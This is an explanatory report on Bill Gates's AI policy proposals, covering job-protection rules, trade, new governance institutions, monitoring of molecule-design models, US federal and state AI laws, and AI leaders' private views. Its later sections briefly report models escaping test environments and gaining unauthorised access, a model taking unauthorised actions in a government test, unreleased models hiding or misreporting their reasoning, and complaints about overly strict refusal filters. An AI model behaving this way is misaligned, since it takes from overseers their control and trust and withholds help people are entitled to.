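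The contract also includes a charge much like Gates's robot tax. Shipping containers greatly reduced the work of handling loose cargo, and since 1960 shipping companies have paid a royalty on containers that union members do not pack or unpack. Two more royalties followed in 1971 and 1977. All three are $1 a ton, so together they add $30 to the cost of shipping a container with 10 tons of cargo. Two top up dockworkers' pay, and the third helps fund their health care. The money therefore goes mainly to people who still work at the ports, whereas Gates wants his tax to help people who have lost their jobs.

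### Dismissing people because of AI

Two Chinese rulings protected individual workers without reserving their jobs for people. A technology company in Hangzhou tried to move an employee to a much worse-paid position because AI could do his work, and dismissed him after a dispute over the move (Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, 2026). The courts ruled the dismissal unlawful, partly because the company was not downsizing or in difficulty (WHRO, 2026). He received more than 260,000 yuan, about $38,000 (Jungco's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, 2026). In Beijing, an arbitration panel said that adopting AI was a business choice and the company could not shift the burden to its employee (NPR, 2026).

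Companies can still use AI under these rulings, but they may have to compensate the people it replaces. In the earlier example, a robot saved the employer $23,060 a year, enough to recover $38,000 in about 20 months. Compensation would give the worker time to retrain, and nobody would have to decide which occupations deserve protection. However, it would not help young people whom companies never hire.

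California enacted a law this autumn that reserves the decision to dismiss a worker for people (Dent's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, 2026). From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and a person must review decisions that rest mainly on such systems (CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). An employer could still replace a whole department with AI, as long as a person made the decision.

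California will also make employers disclose some layoffs caused by AI, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026). That could help economists work out how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI, though employers may prefer to give other reasons for layoffs.

### Catching companies that cheat

New Jersey fines stations $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for each later one. Having one attendant on duty for 16 hours costs $256 in wages, so a station that paid a $500 fine once a month would save money by breaking the law. The self-service ban probably works because any passer-by can see a violation, and because attendants stop drivers who try to fill their own tanks.

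Penalties on the docks are much harsher. The union can demand an audit by an independent firm, and an employer that has broken the automation rules pays $10,000 a day. If the employer refuses to admit the violation, union members may stop work. Staffing one operator position around the clock costs about $1,300 a day at the current top wage of $54 an hour, so an employer would have to replace at least eight such positions to save more than the fine. Union members at the terminal would also notice that the operators were missing.

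Therapy is harder to police because it happens in private. Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, but it relies on complaints, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. People who like their AI therapist have little reason to complain. The law does influence companies that sell openly. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn what the law required.

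Gates's reserved jobs would vary in the same way. Neighbours and building workers could easily spot a bricklaying robot, but an inspector visiting an insurance office could not tell whether a clerk had written a letter or only sent one written by AI.

### Which rules last?

Lawmakers often want both to improve safety and to protect jobs, so their stated reasons are a poor guide to a rule's purpose. Reuters notes that the train rule followed a union campaign and a serious derailment in Ohio. A better test is whether the rule would end if a machine proved as safe as a person.

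| Rule | Stated reasons | Would it end if machines proved as safe? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey petrol | Safety and jobs | No |
| Train crews | Safety | Yes, for railways that apply |
| Illinois therapy | Patient safety and jobs | No |
| Dock automation | Jobs | No, at least until 2030 |
| California dismissals | Human control and dignity | No |

A rule that depends on safety evidence can be challenged whenever the evidence or the government changes. The rail agency proposed a minimum crew size in 2016, dropped the proposal in 2019, lost in court over that decision in 2021 and issued the present rule in 2024. The rule has survived a change of president partly because the Trump administration defended it. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen gave the administration full credit for doing so. The rule will probably become harder to defend as train automation improves.

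Rules that protect jobs can last much longer if a powerful group wants them. New Jersey's voters like having gas station attendants, and dockworkers can close the ports, as they did for three days in 2024.

A rule based on dignity would also need lasting public support, because it would apply even if robots gave better care. New Jersey's ban is weak evidence of whether voters would accept such a rule, because the ban costs a driver perhaps $29 a year, while reserving care for people could cost a family $20,800 a year in the earlier example of 40 hours of care a week. The rule would probably survive only if taxpayers shared the cost.

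### What happens to trade?

Local services such as care and filling petrol tanks need little protection from imports, because someone has to do the work on the spot. Ports are more exposed to competition, because ships can go elsewhere. The dockworkers' contract covers the coast from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company cannot avoid it by switching to a nearby port, but it could send some cargo through Canada or the West Coast.

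Manufactured goods would need import rules. The simplest is a tariff on all imports of a reserved product, but that would also penalise foreign companies that employ people. In the earlier example, a table takes five hours to make and costs $150 if people do the work or $100 if robots do. To protect tables made by people at home, the government could charge a 50 percent tariff on imported tables or $10 for each hour of robot work used to make them.

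| Who made the imported table | Cost before charges | With a 50 percent tariff | With $10 per robot hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | $100 | $150 | $150 |
| Robots for four hours, a person for one | $110 | $165 | $150 |
| People | $150 | $225 | $150 |

Under the tariff, the table made by people becomes the most expensive import, the opposite of what Gates wants. The hourly charge avoids this, but customs officers cannot tell from a finished table how long a robot worked on it. Foreign factories would have to keep records and admit auditors, and importers without proof would have to pay as if robots had done everything. The European Union has a comparable system for carbon, under which importers of steel and some other goods pay for the emissions from producing them.

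The rules would also have to cover parts, or a company could import table tops and legs from an automated factory and pay a person to screw them together.

International law might not allow such rules. The World Trade Organization generally requires members to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. A government that banned robots at home could say it was treating both alike, but exporters would answer that a table made by robots is the same product as one made by people. WTO rules allow exceptions for purposes such as public morals and health, but not simply for protecting jobs. Members may temporarily restrict a surge of imports that seriously harms an industry, but normally for no more than eight years, which is too short to protect Gates's 55-year-old builder until retirement.

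Remote office work is the hardest to protect, because nothing passes through customs. If a country reserved paralegal work for people, a law firm could email its documents to a contractor abroad and get back an AI-written summary. The government would have to regulate the law firm instead, for example by letting it hire only contractors that certify that people do the work. Inspectors would struggle to check the certificates, for much the same reason that tax officials would struggle to collect a token tax on AI that companies use abroad.

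Another approach might follow Illinois's therapy law, which covers anyone who offers therapy to people in the state, wherever the provider is based. A government could similarly require a licensed local professional to take responsibility for each piece of legal work. A lawyer would still sign each document, but the paralegals who used to prepare them could lose their jobs.

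## What new institutions does Gates want, and could they be built in time?

Gates wants each country to have a body that can direct AI policy across government departments, and he wants a new global organisation for risks that cross borders. Judging by past treaties, the global organisation would take three or four years to open and much longer to work well. Countries could set their own rules for the most dangerous models without waiting for it.

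### What he proposes

Gates calls creating new institutions his highest priority and "a monumental task". He thinks AI affects too many areas for any existing institution to manage. A labour department may understand the job market but not the security risks, and a business regulator may understand market power but not how AI affects children.

Departments can also work against each other. An education department might buy AI tutors for every school while the labour department tries to protect teaching assistants and the tax authority taxes schools on the tokens they use. Gates wants someone with the authority to decide which aim comes first.

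Gates leaves the details to a public process. National leaders would regularly bring together economists, technologists, business leaders, labour experts and workers to find out where existing institutions are failing and what new powers they need. Countries that host the leading AI developers or control key parts of the supply chain would start meeting now, before competition makes cooperation harder. He welcomes ideas from AI companies but does not want them in charge, because in a democracy these decisions are not theirs to make.

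Gates is more specific in his December letter to Congress. He asks for a single executive-branch office to direct AI policy across agencies, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026). *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that he also asks Congress to require companies to share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models, and to let federal regulators enforce restrictions.

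Gates writes that even a well-organised country "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). A virus designed with AI in one country can infect people in all the others. He therefore wants a global organisation that combines elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

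### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and shipped 60, the inspectors should find 40 there.

An AI agreement would need similar verification, since no government will restrain its own companies if it suspects that a rival is cheating. Inspectors could count advanced chips and check what large data centres use them for. But a model is much harder to track than uranium because it is a computer file, which someone can copy without anything going missing.

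Inspecting data centres would also miss some of the models Gates fears most, because a specialised model that designs molecules can need far fewer chips to train than a leading chatbot.

The nuclear system also puts the fewest limits on the strongest countries. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and it requires full inspections only of the others. A similar system for AI would have to start with the leaders, the United States and China, which have the most to hide from each other.

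### Aviation rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft, and other countries accept certificates that meet the standards, so an airline can fly a Brazilian-built jet to Paris without France testing it again.

The equivalent for AI would be a common safety test, so that a company whose model passed in the United States would not have to repeat it in Japan. Gates urged the US government in November to consider uniform benchmarks for models' safeguards and monitoring, according to 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese report on his appearance at a Financial Times conference.

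Countries can enforce aviation standards by turning away unsafe foreign airlines. An unsafe AI model is harder to keep out because people can download it from abroad.

### The ozone agreements

The 1987 Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those in refrigerators and spray cans. Members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got more time, and a fund helped them pay for substitutes. Every member of the UN eventually joined.

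Trade pressure could work for AI too, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The countries where those companies are based could agree to sell chips only to countries that accept inspections. Such an agreement would do little about models that run on ordinary computers.

A phase-out is harder to copy because industry found substitutes for the chemicals, but AI has no substitute and Gates does not want to abolish it. A phase-out timetable would work better for a specific practice, such as releasing powerful biology models with safeguards that users can remove.

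Members of the protocol can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its rules, because AI is changing so fast that a safety test written in 2027 could be out of date a year later.

### How long would it take?

| Model | Start | In force | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | 1953, US proposal | 1957 | 1970, treaty requires most members to accept full inspections |
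| Aviation rules | 1944, conference in Chicago | 1947 | 1999, regular audits of national authorities |
| Ozone agreements | 1985, general convention | 1989, first binding limits | 1996, rich countries end production of the main chemicals; 2010, poorer countries follow |

If governments started on an AI organisation in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would open between mid-2029 and late 2030, about when Gates expects robots to start competing for construction work. It might be in time for many of the job losses he predicts, though these are mostly a matter for national governments. It would be late for biological weapons and cyberattacks. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates said in a September interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times that AI had crossed the danger thresholds for both early in 2026.

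An organisation can also take decades after it opens to get the powers it needs. IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency got wider inspection powers in 1997, 40 years after it opened, but these apply only in countries that agree to them.

Governments could save some time by setting up a temporary body first. After the Chicago conference, a temporary aviation organisation began work in 1945, while countries were still ratifying the treaty.

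A bigger obstacle is the lack of American support, which all three agreements had. The United States proposed the IAEA, hosted the aviation conference and pushed for strong limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. But 凤凰网 reports that President Trump has rejected work on AI guidelines for the G20 group of large economies, calling it a globalist plot. Gates said at the same conference that there was little point in acting without the United States, so the world was stuck.

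### The comparison with 9/11

Gates points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States carried out its largest government reorganisation since the Second World War to improve one function, national security. He argues that AI will require much more.

President George W. Bush opened a White House office to coordinate homeland security within a month of the September 11 attacks, but it had little control over other departments' budgets or staff. Congress then created the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in January 2003 and absorbed all or part of 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees. The FBI and the CIA, which had failed to share important information before the attacks, were not moved into the department. In 2004 Congress passed a law to put a single director over the intelligence agencies.

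This history supports Gates's warning that reorganisation takes years, but it suggests that a merger is the wrong model for AI. Almost every department deals with AI, so combining all the relevant offices would mean merging much of the government. The central office in his December letter is more practical and could open within months. To avoid the weakness of Bush's first office, it would need some control over money. If it could only hold meetings, it could not stop a department from buying an AI tutor that another department considers unsafe.

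The United States already has a similar body, a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator urged Clayton and the White House science director to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks. That approach is still much narrower than Gates's agenda, which includes jobs, taxes and children.

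Congress reorganised the government only after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas Gates wants it to act before a disaster. He seems to doubt that it will. Just before he published the essay, he said at an Axios event that he hoped AI-related incidents would get the country to "wake up", Fried reports.

### Monitoring models that design molecules

Gates's most specific proposed rule is mandatory monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, including free ones. He told Klein that only governments used to be able to design a new pathogen, but that small groups with the latest AI tools now can too. He told The New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

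Free models are the hardest to monitor, because anyone can run one on a private computer and switch off its safeguards. Constantin reports that Gates would let these models remain free and customisable but require people to run them on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards remain on. In his letter to Congress, he also proposes prohibiting companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards.

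For the models it covered, this would end open release as it works today. A university could still use a free model to search for new antibiotics, but not on its own unmonitored computers. Researchers with confidential data or a poor internet connection would lose the most. The rule would not affect models people have already downloaded, and an American law could not stop developers in other countries from releasing more. Gates's national rule therefore needs international agreement to work fully, though it could reduce the danger before then.

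Monitoring would also produce many false alarms, because almost everyone who designs molecules has a good reason for doing so. Suppose a monitor screens a million requests a day, 10 of them from would-be attackers. If it catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other requests, it raises about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 32 people working full time.

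Blocking every flagged request would be cheaper, but it would delay legitimate research. Gates complains that Anthropic set the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too strictly, so people who ask about cancer get answers from a weaker model. One solution is to give verified researchers more freedom, much as pharmacists are allowed to handle drugs that the public can't.

"Any model able to design new molecules" is also too broad for a law, since it would include software for developing detergents and batteries. A better threshold might be the ability to design or improve viruses and toxins. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. A government could, for example, delay a model's release if tests showed that it helped untrained people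 complete steps towards making a pathogen.

No monitor will catch every attacker, so Gates also wants governments to test air, sewage and blood for new diseases. That would help against natural epidemics too, and it would work no matter which AI model an attacker had used.

### Trump's June order

President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text of an earlier order and did not want to hinder America's lead over China, PBS News reported. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

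*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, tells officials to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

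All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise any licensing or advance-approval requirement. The 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, so the public may get it later still. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the 30 days as ending at public release.

Gates told GeekWire that "the whole thing seems so empty to me", and asked what the threshold was and what would happen when a model crossed it. The order does create a threshold, but it is secret. The order would not let the government delay the release of a model that crossed it, even if the NSA found that the model could shut down a power grid.

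The order does more on cybersecurity than the word "empty" suggests. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, says the order "builds significant institutional architecture" even though it is voluntary in form. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. A month of access also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that a new model can find.

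Gates's criticism is much stronger on biology. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a deadly virus but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model.

Secrecy makes the system hard to judge. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well on them. But the White House has also chosen not to publish the voluntary framework, which the order does not classify, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

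The government also has little capacity to test models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI systems. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That makes the centre a weaker model for Gates's plan, because inspectors need the freedom to publish findings that embarrass a company or the president.

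### Laws and international bodies in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by making some AI safety measures compulsory. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial technology news site The Paypers, describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois law.

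| Rule | Main requirement | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order | None; companies may let the government test models for hacking ability | June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
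| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Gates's biology rule | Everyone who offers a model that can design molecules keeps it monitored | Not law |

The state laws mainly require large companies to tell governments and the public what they are doing. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but a company with an adequate safety plan does not need the state's permission to release a model. The Illinois audits come closest to Gates's proposal, because an outside auditor checks whether the company does what it promised.

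These laws depend largely on the size of the developer, whereas Gates's rule depends on what a model can do. A start-up with $5 million in revenue could release a dangerous biology model without falling under New York's law. The European Union's AI Act is closer to Gates's approach in that it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they give the models away.

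The most ambitious federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Gates also wants a central authority, but he has not asked for a ban on superintelligence.

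In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year and an annual Global Dialogue for governments to discuss AI. Neither body can inspect a company or set binding rules, and both deal only with non-military uses. Scientific assessments helped governments tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, so the panel could be useful to a stronger organisation later. But the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

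The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. None of these steps gave either country a way to inspect the other's AI.

Gates wants progress with China on cyber and biological risks by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit of rich democracies in 2027. China does not belong to the G7, so the US and Chinese governments would have to negotiate elsewhere. They could begin with biology, since an engineered virus could kill people in both countries no matter who released it.

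Some AI companies might welcome a global body, since it would restrain their competitors as well as themselves. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and former Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have supported a global committee to oversee AI and control its pace.

### Can existing agencies do the job?

Oren Etzioni would rather use existing regulators. He notes in GeekWire that Gates says new institutions will take years to build but also that "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." Etzioni thinks both statements are true and sees the conflict between them as the problem.

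He gives three examples of what agencies could do now. The FDA, which already reviews medical software, can decide how doctors may use AI in diagnosis. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can pursue fraud that uses AI. Banking regulators can remind banks that they may not refuse someone a mortgage just because a model recommended doing so. He accepts that a global body might work in the long term but calls the UN a warning about international bureaucracy.

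Gates's two statements are consistent. If an institution takes four years to build, that is a reason to start early. Etzioni's objection is about those four years, and the August essay says little about how governments should manage them. The warning about the UN is also incomplete, since airlines around the world rely on standards set by ICAO, a UN agency.

Etzioni's examples all concern particular uses of AI, in which an agency already knows the industry and has legal powers. They apply less well to AI's general abilities. The FDA can review a program that diagnoses cancer, but that authority does not cover a free model that could help someone design a virus. The FTC can punish fraud after it happens, but punishment after a pandemic would come too late. None of his examples provides a way to settle disputes between existing agencies.

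The two approaches can work together. Etzioni's column ends by recommending the regulators we already have "while somebody works on the ones we don't". Gates's December letter moves closer to Etzioni's position, since Congress could give the new enforcement powers to an existing regulator. For instance, Congress could require monitoring of biology models and put the Commerce Department's testing centre in charge, with more staff and legal protection from political interference. That would fill a gap in the law without waiting for a new department or a treaty.

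In 1926, the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to license pilots and certify aircraft. When governments met at the Chicago conference 18 years later to write international aviation rules, they had national ones to build on.

Congress may be more willing to act from January, when Democrats take the majority. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But a bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, and Trump wants the industry to regulate itself. A narrow rule on biological weapons would have a better chance than a new department, because it would not affect most AI companies' products.

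## Are AI leaders privately as worried as Gates says?

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI do see serious risks, and by September 2026 they were saying so openly. Gates also claims that most technology executives hide their fears, and do so to protect their fundraising. Both claims are harder to confirm, partly because the published interviews do not identify the executives who confided in him.

Gates made these claims in interviews published with the essay. He told The New York Times that people who understand how good AI is getting are "very worried" in private, but that few executives will admit it. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes his version of what they now tell each other: "Hey, man, don't say that. It's bad for us." He said the reason is that they are trying to raise the next trillion dollars. He told Axios, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned."

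Gates told GeekWire that the leaders he knows all share the worry, and described this group as "basically everybody but Elon". He may have meant that SpaceX's Elon Musk is the one leader he doesn't know, rather than the one leader who isn't worried. That reading fits Musk's record better. Musk called AI "quite dangerous technology" in 2023, when Gates was saying "there's no threat" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*). In September 2026, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

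Gates exaggerates how alone he is. He told Semafor he was in "a state of shock" at being "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy. Tech Brew quotes the remark and adds that Amodei might dispute it. Gates himself described Amodei to The New York Times as "the most open about the downsides". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

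### Has AI crossed the five thresholds?

Gates listed five thresholds for GeekWire: easier biological weapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses, and loss of control. He said "we're in the process of crossing every single one", but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because it includes a developer's statement about its own model. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release the model widely but limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Gates's own evidence, Constantin reports, is that models now find bugs in code that people had checked for more than 20 years.

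Developers have also lost control of some models for a time. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart this summer, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Still, Gates accepts that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, according to *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He considers misuse by people the more imminent danger. The phrase "in the process of crossing" is roughly accurate for this threshold.

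The best evidence on emotional dependence is the study of AI companions that Gates cites, in which people with few friends were the most likely to turn to a chatbot for company. Gates's threshold is only that companies build machines people come to depend on, and some people probably do depend on them.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In September Gates said that AI able to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people "exists today". Anthropic's strict filters, which Gates complains about, suggest that the company takes the danger seriously, since it would be unlikely to annoy paying customers over a danger it considered imaginary. But the filters are a precaution and do not prove that the model could guide an untrained person all the way to a working weapon.

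Gates also puts the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reports. He may mean expected deaths, since an engineered disease could kill far more people than a natural one. He can hardly mean the yearly chance of an attack, because if a severe natural pandemic had a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, an attack would be certain every year.

Job losses are the weakest case. According to Constantin, Gates himself told Ezra Klein in September that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed. That agrees with the national job figures, apart from weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Gates is forecasting that AI will cross this threshold, which it has not yet done.

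### How worried are the leaders?

Amodei's public position is close to Gates's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, and says developers must improve their models more slowly. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outpacing safety work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company, according to Nolan.

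Delays hurt AI companies that are racing each other, so they are better evidence of worry than what the companies say. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August. In September it paused training for the second time in less than three months while it looked for ways to stop its models going beyond the limits researchers had set. Anthropic temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after finding that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a British government test, Osmonbekov reports.

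But the delays were short. On 28 August, two days after Gates's essay appeared, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI's leaders seem worried enough to delay their work, but not enough to stop it. Gates told The New York Times that the industry was "just full speed ahead", which overlooks the delays.

Some people who have worked for these leaders have gone further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior Anthropic researchers supported him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10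 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

All three worked at Anthropic, which has long attracted people who worry about AI, so their views may not be typical. Coxon said that staff at Anthropic understand the risks well, but that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His description of OpenAI seems to conflict with Gates's claim that everyone is worried.

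Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5 percent. When the question was specifically about this happening because people lose control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher. Answers that change this much with the wording are rough guesses, and Hubinger's figure probably is too. Still, the survey shows that serious concern was common among researchers before the current rush to sell shares in AI companies.

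Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the clearest public dissenter. He said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific in an interview (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He has also described fears about AI's existential threats as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

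Huang only partly contradicts Gates, because his denial is narrow. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was talking about whether AI will end the world by 2030. A person could see no chance of that and still worry about cyberattacks or lost jobs, and Huang does expect AI to disrupt many jobs. Weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. If Gates counts Huang among the people he knows, either Huang is more worried than he lets on or Gates's "everybody" is an exaggeration.

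### Do they hide their fears?

Coxon's account is the best support for Gates's claim, because he worked at two of the companies and reached the same conclusion. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

Gates has unusual access to AI leaders, including the OpenAI leaders who visited him in 2022. Axios reports that he named many leaders of big technology companies and AI laboratories in its interview, but its article does not print the names, so readers cannot compare what a particular executive told Gates with what that executive tells the public. These leaders may also express more worry to Gates than they feel, since people tend to agree with someone who is visibly alarmed, or at least to dwell on the points where they agree.

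Some of what alarms Gates was already public. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, as an example of experts who doubt that people will be able to control advanced AI. Greenblatt had expressed that doubt on a popular podcast two weeks before the essay came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly warned about AI more than other companies have, which makes it hard to believe that their leaders are hiding their worries outright. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks when both companies published warnings that AI was advancing too fast for regulation to keep up. Altman, Pachocki and Amodei all spoke about slowing down within about three weeks of Gates's interviews. Gates's complaint that few executives would speak publicly was therefore already doubtful for these two companies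 in August and out of date by mid-September.

It could still be true of executives at larger companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which sell AI to other businesses or build it into their own products. Coxon's account does not cover them. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, had repeatedly called publicly for a global response to superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026).

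Leaders can also sound more worried in private than in public without misleading anyone. Suppose a chief executive thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. She can truthfully tell Gates that she is very worried, because 2 percent is a terrible risk when billions of lives are at stake, and truthfully tell a reporter that she expects things to go well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build it and how societies govern it. An executive who believes this may also fear the technology but trust her own company with it.

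Employees' complaints in November suggest that AI leaders are less worried than Gates says. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and some of those models have hidden their reasoning or given researchers a false account of it. Several employees said their executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are.

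If they are right, the people at the top are less worried than their staff, whereas Marks says that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, who see the test results, rather than chief executives, who also have to deal with investors and customers. Or executives may be hiding their fears from their employees, which would support Gates. Anonymous complaints can't establish which explanation is right. Anthropic told Madison Mills that it may slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

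### Is money the reason?

Gates's explanation is appealing because an executive who frightened investors could lose a great deal of money. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan.

The timing of the warnings fits poorly with this theory. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidential papers for their share sales in the same fortnight as they published their warnings about AI. Amodei called for a slowdown shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale and, Madison Mills reports, repeated the message when the company went public. If talk of danger ruined fundraising, he would have had the most reason to avoid it at those times. Companies that sell shares in the United States must also tell investors about the risks, so keeping quiet could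 get them into legal trouble.

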